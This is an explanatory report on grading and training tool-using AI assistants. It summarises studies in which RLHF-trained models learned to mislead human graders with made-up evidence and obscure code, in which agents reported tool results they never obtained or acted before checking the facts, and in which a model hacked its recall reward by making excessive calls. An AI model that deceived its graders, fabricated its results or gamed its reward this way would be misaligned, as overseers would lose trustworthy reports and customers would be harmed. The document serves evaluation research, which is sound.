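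First impressions also affected other grades. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a completely different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

The models and crowdworkers were from 2023, and the researchers used their own judgements as the expert standard. Newer work suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure (2025)*, a small, specialised group of evaluators from one institution relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. They also reported an overwhelming mental load, which may help explain their shortcuts.

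Grading style and substance separately can help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad (2025)*, models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes about public contracts. The examining committee thought their style and language were exceptionally good, but the models cited statutes that don't exist or applied real ones where they were irrelevant. In a single overall mark, the fluent writing could have offset some of these errors.

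Telling graders that a machine wrote the answer probably won't make them sceptical enough. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong? (2026)*, 94% of the people advised by a language model recognised it as an AI, but participants still rated the AI advisers as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than the human ones. Being right helped the human advisers more clearly than the AI ones. These people were receiving advice rather than grading it, and a paid grader with instructions may be more careful.

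### Training a model to convince its graders

A consistent weakness in the graders does limited harm when a company compares two versions of an assistant, because it affects both. The comparison becomes unreliable if training changes how often the graders err. The graders in the earlier example catch half of the bad conversations and pass 88% of the sample. If a new version is no better but its failures are more convincing, and the graders catch only 35% of them, the pass rate rises to 91%.

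Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens under ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from the public comparison site LM Arena (now Arena). For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because graders in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

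People then graded answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program. The false-pass rates below cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False passes before | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
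| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more accurate than before training. The trained question-answering models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so graders relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. Graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the faults they missed.

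The time limit made the graders' job very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people can read properly in 3 minutes. Even before training, graders were wrong more than 40% of the time on two-option questions, where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without seeing the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw just the beginning of the story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it learned to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

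Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. When they again withheld most of the story, as in the original setup, the newer model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and they suggest that its tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

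They did not repeat the human grading or retrain the other two models. They accept the general danger. Carroll was one of the researchers who trained models on simulated users' approval and found that the models learned targeted manipulation, and they agree that live products trained on user feedback have misled people. They object that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training on paid graders' verdicts has this effect.

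That seems right, and it limits what the experiment can prove about standard practice. The graders' false passes still fairly measure how people cope with polished wrong answers under time pressure. A company can also easily reproduce the flaw in the code. If graders read the airline assistant's messages but not the booking record, a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to reward messages that sound like a successful refund. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on the correct answers misled graders far less often when it was wrong, which is a good reason to give graders the records before asking them for more verdicts.

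### What graders catch in code that passes its tests

Automatic checks miss faults that experts notice easily. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real software tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests written by the original programmers 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code.

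Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person an average of 26 minutes each. The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours, so a submission that isn't ready to merge may still save time.

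This was a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the people who run the projects. In METR (2026), four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three projects. Five models wrote the patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

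The maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower when based on the maintainers' verdicts than when based on the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests seldom failed valid patches. The other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

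These agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. Stronger models have also appeared since.

Experts can also write down their standards for repeated use. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a maker of coding agents. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria for merging a patch. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. That score is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, although Hyrax presents it as 86.6% of AI patches failing the standard.

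### When maintainers rejected code their projects had accepted

METR tested whether the maintainers were just fussy by including 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

The maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change, which may explain some of this. Even so, an expert's rejection is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the average gap between tests and maintainers would have been 35 points instead of 24.

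The adjustment is uncertain because a rate of 68% based on 47 patches has a margin of error of about 13 points. For the model that scored 50%, the true score could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Minor objections can't explain the whole gap, though. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there, so many of their objections to human work were minor. When METR counted every patch rated 80% or higher as a pass, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

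Deciding whose standards should count is harder. Large projects need consistent documentation and style because hundreds of people work on the code, but someone writing a small program for personal use may reasonably accept a patch that those projects' maintainers would reject. A company's graders may likewise penalise a blunt answer that its customers would prefer. Lambert lists other habits that can pass from graders to the model, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. Length and formatting biases are relatively easy to detect and correct, but sycophancy is harder because it comes from tastes that nobody thinks to mention in the instructions.

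A company can copy METR's check by mixing conversations with known correct grades into the graders' queue. The airline could include proper refusals that left customers angry and empty promises that left them happy. The company could then use the shares that graders get right as a and b in the Rogan–Gladen formula. If either share fell, the company would know that its graders need retraining or better access to the records. But this check covers only faults that the company already knows about. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's testers could say only that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them. Graders therefore also need a way to report concerns that fit none of the categories, and someone responsible for following them up.

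## Audits of automatic tool-call checks

Code can check every test conversation in seconds, and confident wording, which sways human graders, doesn't affect its results. But people write the rules and reference answers that the code applies, and any mistake they make recurs on every run. Since 2025, several research groups have audited the checks in public benchmarks (sets of test tasks for comparing models) by reading the records of what the assistants did.

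### One booking, three checks

The simplest check compares the assistant's tool call with a stored reference call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark built around this method. BFCL converts each call into a syntax tree, which separates the tool's name from its arguments, and then checks the name, the arguments and their types. The benchmark can cover thousands of tools because it looks at the structure of a call instead of running every tool, according to Patil and colleagues. *APIGen* (2024) reports that an early version of BFCL also ran some calls to see whether they worked.

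*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes how BFCL scores longer conversations. After every turn, BFCL compares the state of a simulated system and the model's response with reference answers, and a single mismatch fails the whole task. BFCL also includes requests that need no tool call, to test whether the model invents one, but a model that doesn't respond at all can do well on these.

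The second method looks at the final database instead of the individual calls. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, score each conversation as

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain certain required strings, such as a price. For this to be fair, each task must have only one correct outcome. The designers therefore wrote detailed instructions for the simulated customers, ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that the model seldom or never passed.

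The third method tests whether the facts in the assistant's answer came from its tools. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) extracts prices, dates, identifiers and similar values from the answer and compares them with what the correct tool calls returned.

Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 May and wants to know the price. The search tool finds two flights at $180, HB201 and HB305, and several more expensive ones. The task's designer stored a booking on HB201 as the reference answer. The airline's policy requires the assistant to get the customer's agreement before booking. The table shows each method applied on its own.

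| What the assistant does | Call match | Database comparison | Answer traced to tools | Good result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books HB201 with the customer's agreement and reports $180 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Books HB305, which the customer prefers, and reports $180 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| Books HB201 with the customer's agreement but reports $130 | Pass | Pass | Fail | No |
| Books nothing but says HB201 is booked for $180 | Fail | Fail | Pass | No |
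| Books HB201 without asking and reports $180 | Pass | Pass | Pass | No |

The HB305 booking is a false fail for the first two methods because the designer overlooked a tie. The wrong price is a false pass for the same two methods, though τ-bench would catch it if the designer had listed "180" as a required string. The imaginary booking passes the third method because the flight number and the price both came from a real search. Gurram's validator avoids this by combining the methods. It requires the right tools, arguments and final records, and an answer whose values match the tools' output. Any claim to have changed something must also match the records.

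A booking made without permission can pass every automatic check. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an assistant might process a return that the customer never confirmed.

A call scored as correct can also fail to meet the customer's need. Suppose the customer mentions a meeting in Chicago at 10 that morning, and HB201 lands at noon. If the designer overlooked this when writing the reference answer, an assistant that books HB201 gets full marks and the customer misses the meeting. All three methods compare the assistant's work with what someone decided was correct, so they can't detect a mistake in that decision.

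### The agent that did nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that returned only empty responses. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent that could read the policy and call the tools passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

The empty agent passed because τ-bench includes requests that the assistant should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Like the silent assistant in the refund example, it passed these tasks by leaving the database unchanged.

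The effect on a score can be large. The airline set has 50 tasks, so the empty agent passed 19. If a real assistant passes 25 tasks, including those 19, it scores 50% but has completed only 6 (19%) of the 31 tasks that required action.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent can pass some tasks by printing the entire database. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required strings are copied from the database, and the check only tests whether they appear somewhere in the answer.

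The extra criteria in τ²-bench, such as required tool calls, can close the first loophole, but only where the designer uses them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found that the version they audited passed an agent that transferred a customer who wanted to return two orders to a human without calling the return tool. The expected final database was the same as the initial one, which is odd for a return request, and nothing else in the task required the return.

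A company can easily check its own tests for this flaw by running an agent that does nothing and checking its score. It can then report scores on tasks that call for a refusal separately from scores on tasks that require an action.

Reference answers can also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, and found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. The broken checks lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. An airline that tests against live fares would have the same problem once HB201 was no longer the cheapest flight.

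### Experts against the official verdict

Vaghasiya and colleagues estimated how often benchmarks give the wrong verdict, rather than examining single loopholes. Three experts read the complete records of 496 attempted tasks from four benchmarks, two of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

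| Benchmark | Main method | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database comparison and statements about the conversation | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge compares the answer with reference claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Call match and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge reads the record | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

*Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because BFCL compares calls by fixed rules and needs no LLM judge. This consistency is useful, but any errors in the rules also recur on every run. In 50 of the longer BFCL tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures came from a mismatch between the simulated system's state and the reference. Some of these were real failures, such as a missing action. In others, the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request, or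 the benchmark had stopped the conversation before the agent could correct itself.

Most of the errors on τ²-bench were false fails, by eight to three. In one, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. Those flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The agent had made all five expected tool calls and left the database exactly as expected, but the task failed because the answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this as a retail task, though it plainly belongs with the airline ones.)

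The LLM judges were also inconsistent. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same model and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. By default, the benchmark has a language model write new grading criteria for each task on every run, so the same work can be graded more strictly in one run than in another. A second call to the model then produces the verdict. Each task also has human-written steps, but the software uses them only if the model fails to produce criteria.

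A range grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation of 5.4 points is a better guide to how reliable a single run is. If each task had an independent 69% chance of passing on every run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. The actual scores varied slightly more, which suggests that few tasks passed or failed consistently. With this much noise, two models run once each would have to differ by about 15 points to give 95% confidence that one was better.

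The researchers reran the agent as well as the judge, so they can't say how much of the variation came from each. Judging the same 95 records repeatedly would have separated the two.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as an alternative. It first checks the resulting records with code, then uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overturn a failure found in the records. This is a sensible design, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). But the researchers acknowledge that this rate can't be fairly compared with those of other benchmarks, because the tasks and most of the models differed from those in the audit.

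An automatic check that agrees with experts 95.5% of the time can still distort a comparison between models. In all 19 errors, the benchmark failed a model that the experts would have passed, and the errors were spread unevenly across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none and passed 66 of 70 tasks. GPT-4o-mini had six, so it passed 58 tasks when the experts would have passed 64. These errors widened the gap between the two models from two tasks to eight.

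### How 63.4% became 5.6%

Some tests compare only the assistant's final answer with a reference text. To see what this misses, Gurram rescored 33,583 records from 13 models. The models, most of which are now old, had used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Most of these tools always return the same output for the same input, so a reviewer can work out afterwards what a correct call would have returned.

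The reference texts in this benchmark described tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and contained no temperatures. A string check passed an answer if it shared the beginning of the reference or one of its first few longer words. An answer that mentioned Mumbai could therefore pass whatever temperature it gave. A panel of three LLM judges was stricter but used the same descriptions.

| Model | String check | LLM judges | Full validation |
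|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

The string check placed Gemini 2.0 Flash above o3-mini, but full validation put them at opposite ends of the table. The o3-mini figures come from only 35 records, versus 306 for each of the other models. Few companies would rely on a string check this crude, so the fall from 63.4% to 5.6% is an extreme case. Giving an LLM judge a vague reference is an easier mistake to make, and here it lowered o3-mini's score by almost 30 points.

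The benchmark also stored a reference call for each task, but in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify (38%), the reference call contradicted the request. The program that generated the tasks had often picked values at random for the request and then picked again for the reference call. For example, a customer might ask for a three-day forecast while the stored call specified five days. Gurram therefore worked out the correct calls from the requests. Scoring against the stored calls would have lowered the models' overall accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5% but barely changed their ranking.

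Three human annotators judged 100 records and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. The validator could score 85 of these records and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. A single adjudicator checked those 18 against the tool records, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous.

The annotators agreed closely because they had seen only the same vague references. In eight of the disputed cases, the agent had called no tool and described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had rightly declined, for example because the calendar slot was already taken, but the annotators failed it because the event had gone ahead according to the reference.

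### Reporting a result without calling the tool

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so badly because it ran no tools in 94% of its verifiable records. In about half, it stated results that it could not have known, which Gurram calls fabricated tool use. In a set of runs covering all 13 models, this occurred in none of the records from GPT-4o and in 42.5% of those from Hermes 3, a small open model. The true rates are probably higher, because Gurram's rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

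The software around the model, often called the harness, caused much of the problem. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. When that happened, it accepted the answer and ended the conversation without running the call. Of the 469 records from commercial models that contained no completed tool call, 462 followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of conversations with this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. A company could prevent most of these cases by making the model stop after each call and wait for the result.

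The harness also gave the models no information about what arguments each tool expected. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a current assistant with better software invents results. The use of simulated tools may matter less. On a different set of tasks, four OpenAI models fabricated results 13.8% of the time with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

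Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data. Earlier versions of the paper relied on LLM judges and reached conclusions that Gurram has since withdrawn. The withdrawals are some evidence of Gurram's care, and they illustrate how much the choice of check can change a result.

### When the tool itself is wrong

Even full validation assumes that each tool works as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption on 34 tools that are supposed to change records, drawn from four benchmarks, and confirmed defects in seven of the tools.

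The most troubling example is MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent orders a test or records a measurement, the software returns the message "accepted and executed successfully", but the records don't change. The benchmark's paper describes this as a deliberate simplification, which the agent isn't told about. The grader relies on the success message and checks what the agent tried to write. Scores on these tasks, which ranged from 0% to about 71% across 12 models, therefore measure whether a model composed the right request. That is useful to measure, but a hospital that used the same check wouldn't notice if its own system stopped saving records.

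In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, a banking tool can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't make it stop recurring. The code treats the value "false" as a missing argument and still reports success, so the customer would keep paying every month even if the agent sent the correct call.

τ²-bench has a tool that adds data to a customer's mobile phone plan. Its description says that the phone line must be active, but a programmer had disabled the code that enforced this. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 sequences of calls in which an agent suspends a line, adds data to it and then reactivates it. The benchmark passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 after the researchers repaired it. These sequences were artificial, and none of the ten reference solutions they replayed triggered either of the τ²-bench defects they studied, so there is no sign that the faults distorted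 published scores.

The number of defects is harder to interpret. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose some benchmarks because they already knew of faults in them. AgentDojo is the only benchmark where they audited every tool that changes records, and at least 5 of those 25 tools didn't match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because their automatic checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it. They advise benchmark maintainers to grade changes by checking the stored records instead of the tool's success message.

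### Correct actions taken without checking

An assistant can also reach the right end state by luck. Suppose 95% of customers who report a duplicate charge are telling the truth. An assistant that refunds everyone who reports one, including those who are lying, without checking their accounts will still produce the right records 95% of the time.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 test cases to detect when agents act before establishing the necessary facts. Each case lists the facts required for each action. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for instance, the agent must confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and must find its amount. Looking up another charge for the same amount doesn't count. Code then checks the record of tool calls to see whether the agent had found each fact before it acted.

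The study tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses. In the cases that called for one action, the agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the conversations in which they tried to act. Once they had gathered all the required facts, agents in nine of the ten model-harness combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time, and those in the tenth did so 83% of the time.

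Poor judgement about the facts doesn't seem to be the main cause of the failures. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations the same cases as written decisions, with no investigation needed, and asked them whether to allow, block or defer the action. They answered correctly at least 95% of the time, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to investigate and act for themselves.

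In another experiment, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, and the three combinations they tested still acted in about half of the conversations. Oddly, the agents acted much less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record. One agent acted in 23 of 43 cases without that claim and in 6 of 43 with it.

The tasks are synthetic, and the agents never saw the list of required facts, so some of these failures may reflect disagreement about how much checking is enough. A company would have to decide that for each action. Verifying five facts may be reasonable before a large refund, but it wastes the customer's time when the assistant is only resending a receipt.

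### What code can check in live conversations

All of these audits had test tasks with a known right answer or a way to work one out. In live use, the company has neither, but code can still check four things.

| Check | Airline example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The booking number has six characters | A valid number for the wrong booking |
| Errors returned | The booking system accepts the call | A tool that reports success and does nothing |
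| Policy rules | The booking meets a condition for cancelling | Rules that need judgement, such as whether insurance covers an illness |
| Resulting records | The booking now shows as cancelled | A permitted change that the customer didn't want |

The first two checks are easy to run, and a rise in broken calls is worth investigating, as Cursor found with Composer. But they miss the errors that do the most damage. Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Among runs where the agent's calls went through without an error, 71.0% ended in a wrong answer, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice that it had the wrong city's weather and try again.

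Gurram also tested a simple live monitor that withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8% according to the string check. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have cut it to 37.1%. With full validation, the monitor looked worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, of which the model had got 100 wrong when it ran without the monitor, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that it got wrong. Harmless numbers, such as those in a numbered list, often triggered the rule about numbers.

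A company should compare the conversations a live alarm flags with a random sample of the same size. If graders find as many faults in the random sample, the alarm is no better at finding faults than picking conversations at random, even if it flags many real ones.

Policy checks are more promising because the company already knows its rules. The airline can build its cancellation rules into the cancellation tool, so that a forbidden call fails before any money moves. τ-bench enforces some of its rules this way. Its tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but they leave the assistant to work out how many free bags the customer gets. The airline could also borrow from Lin and colleagues and require the assistant to look up a booking before cancelling it. Code can check the log for that lookup without having to determine whether the cancellation was right.

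To check the resulting records, the company should read them back with a separate query, since the tool's own message may be wrong. It can then compare them with what the assistant told the customer. If the assistant says it has cancelled a ticket but the booking is still active, something has gone wrong, whether or not it should have cancelled the ticket. Finding such claims in the assistant's messages takes a language model or a set of rules. Gurram used rules for a similar task, detecting fabricated results, and an LLM judge agreed with 96% of the cases they flagged, but the rules missed many others.

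The hardest thing to check is whether the assistant acted on what the customer meant. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with the request, and flagging a call about Manchester, for example, when the customer asked about London. This separated altered calls from normal ones, but partly because the test had created that kind of mismatch. The comparison works when the customer states the detail outright, but the customer with the meeting in Chicago never mentioned an arrival time, so the code would have to infer one from the meeting before it could flag HB201.

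## Experiments that trained agents on tool-call rewards

A model trained on an automatic check of its tool calls learns to copy any errors in the reference calls. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on tool-call scores and compared ways of calculating them. Most used small open models and GRPO, the algorithm that Meta settled on for its character chatbot.

### Turning one call into a reward

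The reward that Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) propose in *ToolRL* is the sum of two terms. The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness term runs from −3 to 3. For a single call, code compares the model's call with the reference call and gives points for three things:

- **Tool name:** 1 point if it is right.
- **Argument names:** the number of names that appear in both calls, divided by the number that appear in either.
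- **Argument values:** 1 point for each correct value.

The code then rescales the total:

correctness = 6 × (points ÷ maximum points) − 3.

Suppose a customer asks for flights from Boston to Chicago on 12 May, and the assistant searches for 21 May. The assistant gets 4 points out of 5: 1 for the right tool, 1 for the right argument names and 2 for the correct cities. The correctness term is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8, and the format term brings the reward to 2.8. A perfect call would get 4. A response with no readable call would get −3, so the assistant can't escape a hard task by making a broken call, which Cursor's Composer could do.

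GRPO has the model answer the same request several times, four in this case, and compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If the four attempts earn 4, 2.8, 2.8 and −3, the average is 1.65, so a search for the wrong date, which earns 2.8, has an advantage of about +0.4 and training reinforces it. Once most attempts get the date right, the average rises above 2.8 and training starts to discourage the same mistake. Partial credit therefore reinforces errors early in training, in the hope that the model will stop making them later.

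### How much detail to score

Qian and colleagues trained models on 4,000 examples with four versions of the correctness term, from the detailed one above to one that gives credit only when everything matches. The table shows the models' overall accuracy on BFCL, the benchmark that compares calls by their structure.

| Credit for a partly correct call | Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen, 3B | Llama, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
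| For each matching name and value | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| For each value, but for argument names only if all match | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| For the tool name, but for arguments only if all match | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| None | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

The most detailed reward did best with all three models, though its lead was under 2 points for the larger Qwen. Removing partial credit lowered the other two models' scores in different ways. Llama wrote much worse calls, and its accuracy on one set of call-matching tests fell from 74% to 52%. The smaller Qwen's calls were nearly as good (76% instead of 78%), but it mostly stopped recognising when none of the available tools was suitable, and its score on that test fell from 56% to 12%.

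A bonus for longer reasoning lowered the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 46.2% to 33.2%. Only Llama improved, by less than one percentage point. Giving format as much weight as correctness lowered all three models' scores. Shifting the emphasis gradually from format to correctness improved two of the three models, but switching abruptly made all three worse.

The reward was a poor measure of progress. Models that first learned to imitate example calls earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning than models that skipped this step, but they did worse on the benchmarks.

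A group led by NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion about partial credit. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 to a well-formed response whose call matched the reference exactly and 0 to everything else. This was the most effective reward they tried. Their main models had 7 and 14 billion parameters, and larger models may need partial credit less because they get whole calls right more often.

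### A reward only for the finished task

Both of these rewards need a reference call for every step. In a customer-service conversation, many sequences of calls can lead to the right result, and a reward based on one of them will penalise the others. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore ignored the individual calls and gave a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. They argue that this also prevents a common form of reward hacking, because an agent gets no reward for calls that are well formed but useless.

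GPT-4o played the customers in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, and the model being trained attempted each task eight times per round. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 58.9% to 72.6% on the retail tasks and from 36.0% to 46.5% on the airline tasks. Telecom support is a fairer test because the model had trained on the retail and airline tasks but not on telecom. Its telecom score was 24.8% before any of this training, 19.3% after a first stage of imitating about 2,000 example conversations, and 28.3% after reinforcement learning. Two smaller models also fell and then recovered, and all three finished about 3 points above their starting scores.

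How easily an agent can exploit a final reward depends on what the reward checks. Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's check on what the assistant tells the customer because it was making correct tool use harder to learn. An agent that changed the booking correctly but then quoted the wrong price would therefore have received the full reward. On tasks that call for a refusal, an agent that said nothing would presumably have received it too.

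Conversations grew longer early in training and settled at 21 to 23 turns, so the models don't seem to have learned to stay silent. They transferred customers to human staff less often. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but it could also mean that some customers who needed a person didn't get one.

The experiment included no version trained with partial credit, so it can't show which reward is better for whole conversations.

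### What a final reward leaves out

If all eight attempts at a task fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to recover from tool failures. Without partial credit, 38% of its training tasks would have produced no differences in reward between attempts.

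Its reward gives up to 1 for a finished task, with deductions for long or repetitive attempts. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions completed, so an agent that completes three of four actions gets 0.225. An agent that makes the same call four or more times gets nothing. The partial credit gives agents early in training something to learn from, and the low cap leaves them little reason to stop halfway. The reward gives no credit for correctly giving up on an impossible task, so the designers had to encourage that by other means.

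Imitation training before reinforcement learning also helps because it makes at least one successful attempt more likely. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this stage, their largest model scored 19.3% on BFCL's longer conversations, no better than the original model's 19.6%. With both stages, it scored 28.4%.

A final reward also doesn't show which call went wrong. Training discourages all ten of an agent's calls if one of them ruins the task, and reinforces all ten if the task succeeds, even when nine were pointless. *TACO* (2026) reports that agents trained this way tend to call tools too often. For agents that work with images, it proposes scoring each call by comparing the answer the model would give before the call with the one it would give afterwards, so that a call that misleads the model gets a negative score.

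Rewarding individual tool calls can make an agent less accurate if the reward omits something important. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes an agent that received credit for calls whose stated goals suited the question. It averaged 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search tasks fell sharply to 34.6%. After the researchers added credit for finding useful information and discouraged repeated goals, accuracy reached 59.4% with about 71% fewer calls.

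### Eighteen calls for a three-call question

The clearest case of reward hacking in these experiments comes from chemistry. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that need two to six tool calls, such as finding a compound's database number and then using it to look up the molecular weight. They compared several rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, without any imitation training beforehand.

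One reward measured recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made with the right arguments. The model learned to call almost everything. It averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and about half of the calls it made repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of cases it reached its call limit without answering the question.

By its own measure, the model was doing very well. Suppose a question needs three calls and the model makes 18, including those three. Then

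recall = 3/3 = 1

precision = 3/18 ≈ 0.17

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.29.

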